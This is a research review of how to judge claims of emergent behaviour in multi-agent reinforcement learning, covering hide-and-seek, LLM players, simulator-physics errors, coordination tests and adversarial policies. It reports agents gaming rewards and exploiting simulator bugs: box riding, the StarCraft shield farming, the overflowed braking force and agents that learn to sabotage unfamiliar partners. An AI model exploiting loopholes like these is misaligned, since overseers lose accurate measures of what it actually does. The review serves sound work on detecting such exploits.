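Baker and colleagues varied several conditions, including the scale of training, to find out what the sequence depended on. One comparison varied the batch size, which is the amount of experience used in each update of the network. In their standard setup, agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach the ramp defence. According to OpenAI's account of the study, agents trained with batches of 32,000 or more needed similar numbers of episodes, but those trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the ramp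 defence in the episodes allowed. A team with less computing power might have concluded that the game leads only to shelters and ramps.

Fewer stages appeared when the researchers made the rooms, objects and starting positions more alike from game to game. All agents normally shared one network, but agents with separate networks also went through the six stages, more slowly.

In the most informative comparison, the researchers replaced the game with a reward for reaching situations the agents had seldom visited, a method known as count-based exploration. The agents moved boxes around with no apparent purpose when the count covered only box positions, and they interacted with the objects even less when it covered everything a hide-and-seek agent observes. They built no shelters in either case. Boxes and locks were therefore not enough to produce a shelter, and the competition contributed something.

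Competition didn't always produce the expected strategies either. In a variant where agents had food to protect, the researchers thought they would build a fort around it, but the agents never did.

### The transfer tests

Had the agents learned to build, or only to win at hide-and-seek? Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulated physics:

- count objects that had moved out of sight;
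- find a box, lock it and return to the start;
- lock several boxes in an order that the agent had to discover;
- move boxes onto marked sites;
- build a shelter around a cylinder.

The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on the two locking tasks and the task with marked sites than either agents that began with random networks or agents that had first trained with count-based exploration. They did slightly worse than the exploration agents at counting. On the shelter task, they reached the same final score as the agents with no previous training, but took slightly longer.

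OpenAI concluded that the earlier training "does not drastically improve performance or convergence time". The shelter result is the most informative, since these agents had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. OpenAI attributed the result to the network having learned its skills in an entangled form that was hard to adapt. The skill of moving a box to block a seeker's view apparently depended on seekers being present. The study therefore supports the claim that the agents built shelters in this game, but gives little support to the broader claim that they had learned to use tools.

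### Auditing the claim that nobody specified a behaviour

Reading the reward formula alone cannot show that the designers left the strategy to the agents, because they also chose the rest of the training setup. A fuller audit lists every reward term (including penalties and periods without reward), the starting conditions, the curriculum (including opponents and any earlier training), and the objects and actions available to the agents. For each item, the auditor asks which behaviour it makes more likely and whether that behaviour would still appear without it.

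Applied to hide-and-seek, the audit gives the following list.

| What the designers supplied | What it makes likely |
|---|---|
| A reward for the whole team that depends on line of sight | Putting something solid between the teams, and enclosing every hider, since one exposed hider costs them all |
| A penalty for leaving the play area | Hiding among the objects instead of running away |
| A period when seekers can't move and nobody scores | Carrying and arranging objects at no cost |
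| Boxes that a single action can grab | Building without having to learn how to grip |
| Locks that the other team can't undo | Barricades that hold, and taking tools away from the opponent |
| Two ramps | Climbing over walls |
| Layouts and team sizes that change | General methods instead of one memorised hiding place |
| Opponents that learn from the same games | A counter to each successful strategy |

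The designers had thus supplied all the parts of a shelter and the time to assemble them. Ramp use is perhaps the least surprising stage, because ramps have an obvious purpose where there are walls. Locking the ramps far away before building is more impressive, because the reward comes many steps later and the strategy only makes sense against seekers who have learned to climb. Some of the strategies surprised OpenAI, which said it "did not know our environment supported" them.

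An audit should also cover the versions of the environment that the researchers discarded. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected behaviour in machine learning, describes an early build of hide-and-seek with no boundary. The hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and always won. The hide-and-seek researchers then removed this strategy by enclosing the play area and adding the penalty, although it was just as unprogrammed as the shelter-building they published.

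Adjusting the world was legitimate, since a game that always ends the same way teaches the agents little. But the published world was partly the result of a search by people who hoped for interesting uses of the objects, so an estimate of how often competition leads to tool use would have to count the worlds in which it didn't. The experiment supports a narrower claim than the usual summary. In a world stocked with lockable boxes and ramps, and adjusted until running away stopped working, competition over line of sight was enough for agents to build shelters from those objects and find ways to counter the shelters. None of those steps was specified in the reward, and agents with the same objects but a different incentive didn't take them.

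### AgentGarten and the pretrained player

In October 2026, Chi, Miao and colleagues returned to hide-and-seek in *AgentGarten*. Each player was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that had been trained on vast amounts of text and other data before the first game.

Chi and colleagues used one hider and one seeker. The hider arranged the scene, and then the seeker took its turn. Both agents received first-person images rather than coordinates, and acted by writing short Python programs. A neural network generated the images from the simulator's geometry.

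Each role kept a playbook, a folder of short notes with one lesson in each, while the model's parameters stayed the same between games. The playbooks started empty. After every round of five games, each role reviewed its own programs and the images it had seen, worked out what had gone wrong and added notes for the next round. This is still learning by trial and error against an opponent that also learns, but the lessons are written in words that a person can read.

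Hiders built a shelter from panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, after at most 50. The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively. In one game, a seeker jumped from a ramp, fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

In their abstract, Chi and colleagues present the contrast as a gain in learning efficiency. In the main text, they caution that the figures do not give a direct ratio, because the 2019 agents had to learn physics and competition from nothing, while the new ones only had to turn existing knowledge into working movements. Even that reading is hard to check, because they describe one recorded run and report when each strategy appeared but not how often it succeeded. They also do not compare the results with those of players whose playbooks stayed empty. A model that occasionally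 tries a ramp anyway might well succeed once in 50 games without having learned anything from the first 45.

Four other tasks used a similar procedure, with one episode per round. Two cars crossing a one-lane bridge from opposite ends took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. A wheel loader moving rocks in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 over four rounds. The improvement may be real, but one episode per round is too few to confirm it when scores vary this much.

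### When the model may know the strategies already

Such a player has no reward formula, so the audit has to examine its written instructions instead, and the list of earlier training has to include all the text the model was trained on. Chi and colleagues print the instructions for their four other tasks but not for hide-and-seek. Descriptions of the shelters and ramps from the famous 2019 study are all over the internet, so GPT-6 Astra's training text very probably included some of them. The caveat in *AgentGarten* covers general knowledge of objects and tools, but not knowledge of the solutions to this particular game.

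Researchers have debated the same problem with language models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli reported that groups of language models came to share a convention when they met in pairs and were rewarded for choosing the same word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models might be repeating published research on such games. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it reminded them of anything. Most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move. Barrie and Törnberg argued that an outside observer cannot tell whether a convention emerged among the models or was reproduced from their training data.

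Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025), in their *Reply*, pointed out that the models believed they were playing a single partner. If each pair had stuck to its first success, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different words and the group would never have agreed. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established convention, which wouldn't happen if the models were following a script. Every word was worth the same, so no published result could show which one to choose.

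This last argument is persuasive for conventions, but it doesn't extend to hide-and-seek, where some strategies are better than others and the literature describes which. Flint Ashery and colleagues recognise this distinction. They chose a game without a single right answer because of the risk of leakage, and they report that informal trials with the ultimatum game, whose usual outcome is well known, suggested that leakage might make that game unsuitable for such tests.

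The idea of using a ramp to get over a wall can't count as the model's discovery, because its training data probably included descriptions of seekers doing exactly that. Moving the ramp closer after a failed leap is different, because no publication could have included where that ramp stood or how far short the leap fell. *AgentGarten* is therefore better evidence of a model learning to carry out a known plan than of strategies emerging from competition.

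An easy first check would be to ask the model whether it recognises the game, as Barrie and Törnberg did. But a model can recognise a game without using its training data about it, and it may use training data that it doesn't mention. Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the model can't have seen. For hide-and-seek, it might be enough to make the boxes transparent, or the ramps too slippery to climb, so that the published strategies fail. If the players then found a different way to hide or to get in, and did so more often with their playbooks than without, training data would be a much weaker explanation for their strategies.

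## Checking whether a strategy depends on a simulator error

A simulator exploit is a strategy that works only because the simulator's physics or code is wrong. The seekers that rode boxes to the hiders' shelter used one. Such a strategy still counts as emergent, and on video it can look as clever as any other. Before claiming that agents discovered a way to block, hide or hunt, a researcher therefore has to check whether a simulator error made it possible.

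### Why training finds the errors

Training reinforces whatever raises the reward, including exploiting a simulator error, and such an error is often easier to find than a real skill. Walking takes hundreds of well-timed movements, whereas one twitch may be enough to trigger an erroneous push from the simulated ground. Long training also gives rare accidents more chances to occur. An accident with a one-in-a-million chance per game would have happened about 380 times in the 380 million games before box riding appeared, and training could have reinforced it each time it raised the reward.

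In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs and virtual creatures by selection. Some of Karl Sims's swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast and shot through the water. His simulator used Euler's method, which treats speed and force as constant for the length of each time step. For a weight bouncing on a spring, this method multiplies the energy at every step by

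$$1 + (\omega h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the length of the step in seconds and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of bounces per second. With steps of 10 milliseconds, a weight that bounces once a second has 48% more energy after one full bounce, and a weight that bounces ten times a second has 28 times as much. A real spring adds none. Sims's creatures weren't springs, but their errors also grew with speed, so twitching paid better than swimming.

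### Sources of false energy and false safety

Simulators move bodies in discrete time steps, so two solids can end a step partly inside each other. The physics engine, the part of the simulator that computes motion and contact, then has to push them apart. If it removes an overlap of depth $d$ within one step of duration $h$, the bodies separate at a speed of $d/h$.

*When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this effect in a task where a robot puts a can into a basket. Because of a fixed numerical threshold, the PhysX engine sometimes treated the can as being about 21.5 millimetres inside a thin wall that it wasn't touching. Removing that overlap in one 4-millisecond step gives the can a speed of 0.0215 / 0.004, or about 5.4 metres per second. In one episode the can went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. These errors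 mostly spoiled attempts that were otherwise good. On five container tasks, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an artefact.

Evolved robots have exploited the same kind of push. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, Nick Cheney's simulator for soft robots saved computation by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, the engine pushed them out, and the robots vibrated across the floor. In hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list of such surprises, seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards.

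An overlap can also produce a false success. *Midas* (2022) trained policies to put a peg in a hole, and in many of the successful runs in the Bullet physics engine, the object cut through the container.

Other exploits depend on a constraint missing from the simulator. The hiders could run away forever behind a wall only because the arena had no edge. Box riding was possible because, as *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* explains, an agent's movement action applied a force to its body even when the agent was off the ground. A seeker could therefore stand on a box, grip it and move itself and the box together. A real robot on a box has only the box to push against, so it would need the floor or some other outside support to keep going.

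Some errors are in the software around the physics. Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and it reached nearly perfect scores almost at once. It applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the program sometimes recorded it as zero. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge sets up small battles in which a separate learned policy controls each unit. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that rewards rose as expected in the first experiments, but when the team watched the games, they saw that the units had learned to run out of the area where the policies had control. The game's competent built-in program then took over the fighting. The designers fixed this by changing what happened at the boundary.

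Perfect sensing can make an unsafe strategy look safe. A simulated drone that knows a rival's position exactly can pass with one centimetre to spare every time, but a real drone whose measurements are two centimetres out could hit the rival. In Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with the game Doom, which Dharna and colleagues recount, the policy could even read the simulator's internal state. The simulator was a neural network that had learned to imitate the game, and the policy learned to move so that the monsters' fireballs never formed, which isn't possible in the real game.

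A learned simulator may also be unable to reproduce failures if its training data contains none. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes simulators built from 10,000 rows of recorded walking by the four-legged robot ANYmal D, none of which included a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes inside them, but in all 80 episodes in a physics engine.

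### Exploits and reward loopholes

A reward loophole is a way to collect reward without doing what the designer wanted, and it can exist even when the simulated physics is correct. The StarCraft challenge also had one. Its reward counted damage to enemy shields, and some shields grow back, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the fight. Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, and evolution produced tall, rigid ones that fell over. A more accurate simulator wouldn't have helped, because a real tower would fall too. Sims had to let the creatures settle before he started measuring their speed.

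Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the objective or the environment was at fault, and they admit that the runaway hiders could go in either group. For anyone planning to use hardware, it is more useful to ask whether the behaviour needs something physically impossible. Box riding does, but running away behind a portable wall doesn't, so a robot in an open field might do that for as long as its battery lasted.

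How strange a strategy looks is a poor guide to whether it depends on a simulator error. Antoine Cully's team used an evolutionary algorithm to search for ways a simulated six-legged robot could walk, including one in which its feet never touched the ground. They thought this was impossible, but the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution.

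### Replaying with a smaller time step

The easiest check is to rerun the trained policy with shorter physics steps while keeping the time between its actions the same. If the policy acts every 20 milliseconds, the simulator might take two 10-millisecond steps between actions in the original run and twenty 1-millisecond steps in the rerun. If the time between actions also changed, any difference in behaviour could be due to either the physics steps or the new decision rate.

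Suppose a simulated hopping robot with a mass of 100 grams earns reward for height. It learns to drop 5 centimetres onto a stiff foot instead of pushing off. It lands at 1 metre per second and bounces 4 metres into the air. The simulator treats the ground as a spring that pushes back with 10,000 newtons for each metre the foot sinks into it. At each time step, the simulator calculates the force from the current depth, holds that force for the whole step, and updates first the speed and then the position.

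With steps of 10 milliseconds, a robot that reaches the surface at the start of a step sinks 10 millimetres before the ground pushes back at all. The force is then 100 newtons, and it lasts for the whole of the next step:

$$\Delta v = \frac{F h}{m} = \frac{100 \times 0.01}{0.1} = 10 \text{ metres per second.}$$

The robot arrived at 1 metre per second and leaves at 9. Repeating the calculation with shorter steps, and ignoring gravity during the brief contact, gives these results:

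| Time step | Speed on leaving the ground | Height of bounce |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 9.0 m/s | 4.1 m |
| 5 ms | 1.5 m/s | 11 cm |
| 2.5 ms | 1.04 m/s | 5.5 cm |
| 1 ms | 1.00 m/s | 5.1 cm |

The bounce shrinks towards the height of the original drop, the most a perfect spring could return. The strategy fails the check because almost all of its energy came from the long time step.

A strategy that grows stronger with shorter steps is just as suspicious. When an engine removes a false overlap of fixed depth in one step, halving the step doubles the speed, so the 21.5 millimetres in the can task would give 10.8 metres per second instead of 5.4. If performance falls only a little, the policy may have tuned its timing to the long steps, and retraining with short ones will show whether the strategy comes back. If nothing changes, the time step isn't the cause, but another simulator error may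 be. Box riding would probably pass this test, since the rule that lets agents push themselves along in mid-air is the same at any step length.

Researchers should compare averages over many episodes, because tiny differences grow quickly in some systems. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, found that chaotic motion limited long comparisons between versions of a simulated double pendulum. It also helps to test a simulator change on control episodes without the artefact. Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which PhysX separates bodies, then applied the same limit to 133 such episodes, and no outcome changed.

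### Auditing energy and contact forces

A robot can't gain more energy than its motors and its surroundings put in. For any stretch of an episode,

$$E_{\text{end}} - E_{\text{start}} \leq W_{\text{motors}} + W_{\text{outside}},$$

where $E$ is the energy of motion, height and any springs, and $W$ is the work done by the motors or by outside forces such as wind. The hopping robot has 0.05 joules just before it lands and 4.05 just after, with its motors idle, so the 4 extra joules came from the program. A surplus this large at the moment when the strategy pays off is strong evidence of an exploit. A tiny surplus spread over the whole episode may only be rounding error.

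Zhou and colleagues automated a related check based on velocity. Their program flags an object if its velocity changes by at least 0.35 metres per second within one 4-millisecond step just after it has touched something. It then discards cases that falling or a push from the robot can explain. Five engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible. On two other sets of tasks, though, fewer than a third of the flags were correct, so someone has to look at the clips.

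An energy audit can miss a simulator error, because energy can balance even when the forces are wrong. In box riding, the movement force does the work, so an audit that counts this as motor work shows no surplus. A log of contacts would reveal the error, because the agent accelerates sideways without touching the ground.

A simulator can also be tested directly by checking whether quantities that ought to stay fixed, such as energy or the length of a rigid link, do so. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted fifteen faults in simulators, and with noise-free data their method identified the broken constraint every time. They treat passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for correct physics.

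A check for simulator errors can also be built into training. Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *IndustReal*, trained a robot arm in simulation to insert pegs into holes and measured how deeply the parts overlapped. They ignored the reward from any episode with an overlap of more than 1 millimetre and reduced it for smaller overlaps. With both rules, the policies succeeded in 85 to 88% of simulated trials. With only one rule or neither, success stayed below 40%, even when the researchers counted insertions that relied on overlap. So exploiting the overlap also kept the agent from learning to insert the parts properly. In 600 trials on a real arm, the finished system succeeded in 83 to 99% of attempts, depending on the task. It combined several new methods, so those trials don't isolate the effect of the overlap check.

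### Changing friction and mass

A usable strategy has to work despite small errors in the simulated values for the robot's friction and mass. A researcher can vary each value by, say, 5 or 10% and plot how often the strategy still works. The success rate normally declines gradually. If it collapses suddenly, the strategy depends on one exact value and probably won't transfer, though the cause may be ordinary fragility rather than an error in the physics. If the policy was trained with domain randomisation, its training already included such variation, so the test needs values outside the training range.

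Passing this check is only weak evidence that a strategy doesn't depend on a contact error. Zhou and colleagues started their can in 300 positions inside the basket, with no robot present. PhysX threw the can out from 91% of those positions, and from 90% when they made it ten times heavier.

### Running the policy in a second engine

A different engine has different code and usually different errors. *E2E-Fly* (2026) moves quadrotor policies unchanged from one simulator to another before any real flight. *UniLab* (2026) does this in both directions between two engines, with no retraining. Each policy keeps the reward settings of its training engine, so only the physics changes.

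If the strategy fails in the second engine, it may have been exploiting an error in the first, but engines give different results even for much simpler tests. *RFW-W* (2026) reports drop tests of 2,257 virtual objects in four engines, with the same shapes and physical properties in each. All four engines gave the same result for only 81% of the objects. A policy might therefore fail at a contact in the second engine even if the first engine simulated that contact correctly. It helps to check whether the policy's ordinary skills, such as walking or flying a lap, still work in the second engine when the suspicious strategy doesn't.

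An engine's settings can matter as much as the choice of engine. In the can test, MuJoCo, the engine used for hide-and-seek, threw the can from only 5% of the positions, because it removes overlaps gradually. When Zhou and colleagues made MuJoCo respond to overlaps faster, the figure rose to 42%.

Success in both engines is encouraging, but two engines can miss the same problems. *SimVerity* (2026) compared simulated success with physical deployment for a different kind of agent. Its two simulators agreed on every case that both could evaluate and missed the same physical failures, so the second simulator added no independent evidence.

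### Trying the single manoeuvre on hardware

A team can test one doubtful move without the expense of a full race or hunt. For example, one drone could fly a fixed path while another repeats the overtaking manoeuvre, slowly at first and with a wide margin. If the manoeuvre works, it is physically possible, but the policy may still not choose it, or reach the right position for it, when the rival is free to react.

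A failure on the real machine is harder to interpret, because a delayed motor can ruin a manoeuvre that doesn't depend on a simulator error. One way to narrow down the cause is to replay the commands recorded in flight in the simulator and find the moment when the simulated path diverges from the real one. If the paths diverge at the contact or close pass that gave the strategy its advantage, the failure probably comes from how the simulator models that moment. If they diverge well before it, the test has mostly measured some other difference between the simulator and the real machine.

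### What the checks cannot settle

A strategy can pass all the simulated checks and still fail on a real machine. For example, flying close beneath a rival would pass them all in simulators that don't model downwash. The energy would balance, a smaller time step would make no difference, and a second engine that also leaves out downwash would give the same result.

A strategy that works on real hardware can still depend on chance features of its surroundings. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which Bird and Layzell evolved a physical electronic circuit that was supposed to generate a steady signal. The circuit scored almost perfectly by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from nearby computers. The physics was real, but the circuit would presumably have failed in a room without those computers.

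An exploit can still be good evidence about learning. The hide-and-seek researchers had expected ramp locking to be the final stage, but two more followed. Box riding therefore supports the claim that competition keeps producing new strategies as long as the simulated world allows them, although it doesn't show what a robot could do with a real box.

Nobody knows how often training produces exploits. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions, and Dharna and colleagues present 26. People send in the memorable cases, and nobody counted the projects in which nothing odd happened. Accounts differ even about the runaway hiders. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, while Packt Hub reports that they learned the trick only in rare cases, though both may be true. Zhou and colleagues did count contact artefacts, and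 found them in 80 of 2,060 episodes for one policy on PhysX and in 7 of 700 across two sets of tasks on MuJoCo. But those figures cover accidents during testing, not strategies that training had found and reinforced.

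## Testing whether agents coordinate

To claim that agents hunt or block as a team, a researcher has to show that they respond to one another or gain from acting together. Two simulated hunters can look coordinated on video when each is only chasing the nearest prey, because they tend to arrive together even if they ignore each other.

Agents can get a high team score without coordinating. In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) trained groups of agents to reach a single goal on square grids 8 to 32 cells wide, and measured coordination as the share of test episodes in which every agent reached it. The score was high on small, uncrowded grids and fell sharply as the grids became larger or more crowded. But each agent earned a point for its own arrival, so on an uncrowded grid they could all succeed by finding the goal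 independently. On a large grid, the score may have fallen because some agents couldn't find the goal.

### Measuring a hunt directly

Atif and Atif (2026), in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*, had two predators chase two prey on a 5×5 or 8×8 grid with a few obstacles. A predator could catch a prey alone by sharing its cell. An episode ended after two catches or 200 steps. The researchers varied the agents' bodies across six settings, combining three speed conditions (equal speeds, predators twice as fast, or prey twice as fast) with two stamina conditions (unlimited, or depleted by movement).

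The agents chose their actions using tables instead of neural networks. For every arrangement of the four agents, a table listed how much reward each action was likely to bring. Independent learners each kept a table of their own five actions, while central learners shared one table per team, covering all 25 combinations of two agents' actions. The study tested whether sharing a table helped a team coordinate.

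Every main condition ran for 200,000 episodes with each of 10 seeds. The researchers then switched learning off and ran the trained agents for 500 episodes per seed. Before computing any coordination measure on trained agents, they wrote down twelve time-stamped predictions and the rules for judging them. A difference counted only if it went the same way in at least 8 of the 10 seeds, passed a significance test and reached a minimum size.

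They used seven measures, each of which can mislead when used alone:

| Measure | What it records | What else could raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up | How often the two predators have different nearest prey | Predators that happen to start far apart |
| Catching together | Share of catches with both predators within one step of the prey | Both predators chasing the nearest prey |
| Flanking | How often two predators close to the same prey are on opposite sides of it | Chance |
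| Move dependence | How much one predator's move reveals about the other's in the same situation | A habit that both predators share |
| Partner swap | Extra time to catch prey with an unfamiliar or random partner | A new partner that is simply worse at hunting |
| Pair beats its parts | Extra catches beyond what the two predators add separately | Random partners that drive prey away from the trained predator |
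| Prey spacing | How far apart the two prey stay | Each prey fleeing its own pursuer |

"The pair beats its parts" comes closest to what people usually mean by teamwork. Let $C(A,B)$ be the number of catches per step when predators $A$ and $B$ hunt together, and let $R$ be a predator that moves at random. The measure takes the pair's gain over two random predators and subtracts the gain that each member achieves with a random partner:

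$$G = \big[C(A,B) - C(R,R)\big] - \big[C(A,R) - C(R,R)\big] - \big[C(R,B) - C(R,R)\big]$$

Suppose two random predators make 2 catches in 100 steps, and either trained predator makes 5 with a random partner. Each trained predator then adds 3 catches, so two that ignore each other should make 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. If the trained pair makes 8, $G$ is zero, even though 8 is more than 5. If it makes 11, $G$ is 3 catches per 100 steps, and the predators gain from hunting together. If it makes 7, $G$ is negative, perhaps because both keep chasing the same prey.

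Atif and Atif counted a team as coordinated only if $G$ was positive and its predators caught prey together or flanked them more often than random predators did. The random predators faced the same trained prey, so a trained pair could not appear coordinated just because the prey were weak.

### Ganging up without teamwork

In 20 of the 24 combinations of learning methods and body settings on the 5×5 grid, the trained predators caught prey together more often than random predators did. But in 21 they flanked the prey less, because they mostly approached from the same side. The pair outperformed its individual members in only two combinations, and that advantage disappeared when the predators always took their best move instead of moving at random 10% of the time, as they had in training. On the 8×8 grid, no combination showed coordination. Two predators that each chased the nearest prey would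 produce the same pattern.

Several of the researchers' predictions failed. They had expected predators to coordinate more when the prey were faster or when stamina was limited, since a lone hunter would then struggle. On the small grid, predators caught prey together least often when the prey were faster, and limited stamina usually made joint catches even rarer. If the researchers hadn't written down their predictions, they could easily have explained either result afterwards.

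The shared table didn't produce more teamwork. The central learners caught prey together less often than the independent ones in all 12 comparisons on the small grid, and neither type coordinated on the large one. But each central learner chose its own action by averaging over everything its partner might do. In a variant, both predators carried out the best combination in the table. With faster prey and unlimited stamina on the small grid, the pair clearly did better choosing jointly, making two catches in 23.7 steps rather than 40.8. Atif and Atif still didn't count this as coordination, because these predators caught prey together no more often than random ones. That seems strict, since they concede that their capture measures may miss other forms of teamwork, and this may be one.

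### How a tie-breaking default changed the winner

When several actions have the same value in a table, the program has to choose between them. In the usual implementation, independent learners take the first action on the list and central learners pick one at random. With these defaults on the 8×8 grid, episodes between two teams of independent learners were shorter than those between two teams of central learners in five of the six settings. When both methods broke ties at random, the central learners had shorter episodes in five of the six.

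The tie rule mattered because the agents had seen so little of the larger grid. The 5×5 grid has about 280,000 possible states, and the predators visited 92 to 99% of them. The 8×8 grid has 11.3 million, of which they visited 40 to 58%, about half of those only once. All values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so an untried action had a higher value than most tried ones. On the larger grid, in 51 to 82% of visits for independent learners and 87 to 94% for central ones, the action with the highest value was one the agent had never tried. Many of these untried actions tied, and the tie rule then chose the move.

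Agents that broke ties by choosing the first action on the list, a move to the right, tended to drift the same way, which made their moves look linked. Their move dependence was higher than under random tie-breaking in all 12 combinations of method and setting. The predators never coordinated by the researchers' definition, so anyone relying on move dependence alone would have wrongly reported teamwork.

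Episodes between central learners were shorter mainly because the prey were so easy to catch, not because the predators hunted better. When the researchers matched the tie rules and paired each method against the other, the central learners did worse as both predators and prey in every comparison on the larger grid.

The study provides little evidence about tasks that require teamwork, since one predator could always catch a prey alone. Atif and Atif built a version that needs two predators for a catch but didn't run it. They also tested only two small grids and two agents per team. Neural networks rarely produce exact ties, so this error may not occur in a drone policy. But a drone policy can also face situations it seldom met in training, and far more situations are possible than on a small grid.

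### Private conventions and partner swaps

Agents that coordinate may do so only with the partners they trained with. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. Strangers can only guess, so they score 0.1 on average. Two agents that train together soon settle on one lever, say the fourth, and score 1 every time. Another pair may settle on the seventh and do just as well. But a player from one pair matched with a player from the other will score nothing, because each pair's lever is a convention that a newcomer can't work out from the game.

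If one of the ten levers gives a reward of only 0.9, it is the only one a stranger can single out, so two sensible strangers would both choose it and score 0.9. If they guessed among the other nine, they would average 0.11. Agents trained together to maximise their joint score avoid the 0.9 lever because they can score higher by settling on one of the others. Hu and colleagues therefore proposed other-play, which randomly relabels equivalent options for each agent during training so that no agent can rely on an arbitrary choice. In the lever game, agents trained this way chose the 0.9 lever and coordinated with agents from separate runs.

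A partner swap tests for private conventions. The researcher trains several teams with different seeds, then forms new teams from members that have never met. If $J_{ij}$ is the score when the first player from run $i$ joins the second player from run $j$, the loss over $S$ runs is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J_{ij}.$$

The first term is the average score with familiar partners, and the second is the average with strangers. With ten equal levers, the gap is about 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.

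Such gaps are common but not universal. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) compared teams that had trained together with teams that had not, using five learning algorithms in a particle world and in StarCraft battles. Overall, agents earned more reward with the teammates they had trained with. The Zurich racing drones also did much worse against unfamiliar rivals. But in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers trained from five random seeds did about as well with unfamiliar drivers as with their training partners. Perhaps lanes and routes leave less room for drivers to develop conventions that only their training partners share.

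The swapped partners can be agents trained from other seeds or by other methods, people, or programs that imitate people (*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 2026). Using other seeds takes the least work. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this makes the test too easy, since two laboratories would also write different code. They varied the code of an other-play method for a cooperative card game called Yokai and kept the 11 versions that played competently. Partners from different versions scored 4.85 on average, against 4.89 for partners from different seeds of the same version. Swapping seeds was therefore enough here, but the result covers only one game and one method, which was designed to work with unfamiliar partners.

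An average score can also hide which agents coordinate well with each other. *ConventionPlay* (2026) found clusters of agents that worked well with one another and badly with everyone else, so it is better to publish the score of every pairing than only the mean. Agents can also score badly with strangers without following a different convention. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), agents trained to score badly with strangers learned to recognise them and sabotage the game, although their normal way of playing could be much the same as the strangers'.

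If the gap after a partner swap is zero, the agents may have learned teamwork that works with any partner, or they may not be working together at all. For example, two predators that each chase the nearest prey do just as well when they change partners. A partner swap therefore needs to accompany a measure such as $G$, which shows whether the agents were working together before the swap.

### Opponents that win without fighting

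For competing agents, the equivalent of a partner swap is a new opponent. In 2019, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies* that trained agents can do very badly against one. They took simulated humanoid fighters that another team had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps by self-play against random old versions of their opponents. They froze one of these policies, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as long.

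In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The normal blocker, which stands up and gets in the way, won 47% of games. A new blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, although the blocker hadn't touched it.

The new blocker won by adopting positions that, when the runner observed them, made its network choose bad actions. Gleave and colleagues tested this by giving the runner a fixed, typical position for the blocker instead of its real one. This "masked" runner beat the new blocker in 99% of games, even though it did worse than before against the normal one. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to beat the original runner, since opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games.

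More training helped only partly. After the runner practised against the new blocker, that blocker's win rate fell to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to beat the normal blocker. A runner that practised against both blockers forgot less. When the researchers trained another blocker against either of these retrained runners, it won at least as often as the first new blocker had originally, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

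So a policy can beat all the opponents it trained with and lose to one that barely moves. A researcher who reports that agents learned to block or defend can test the claim by freezing the policy and training a new opponent against it. If the new opponent wins often, the policy has a weakness, but a low win rate doesn't prove the policy is sound, because a longer search might still find a way to win. Atif and Atif ran such a test on their independent learners. On the small grid with unlimited stamina, newly trained prey survived 10.7 to 47.3 steps longer than the original prey, so those predators were also exploitable.

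### Sending a signal and acting on it

When agents can send messages, researchers need to test whether they use them to communicate. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message corresponds to what its sender sees or does next, from positive listening, in which a message changes what the receiver does. Communication requires both, because a receiver can ignore an informative message, as the survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also notes.

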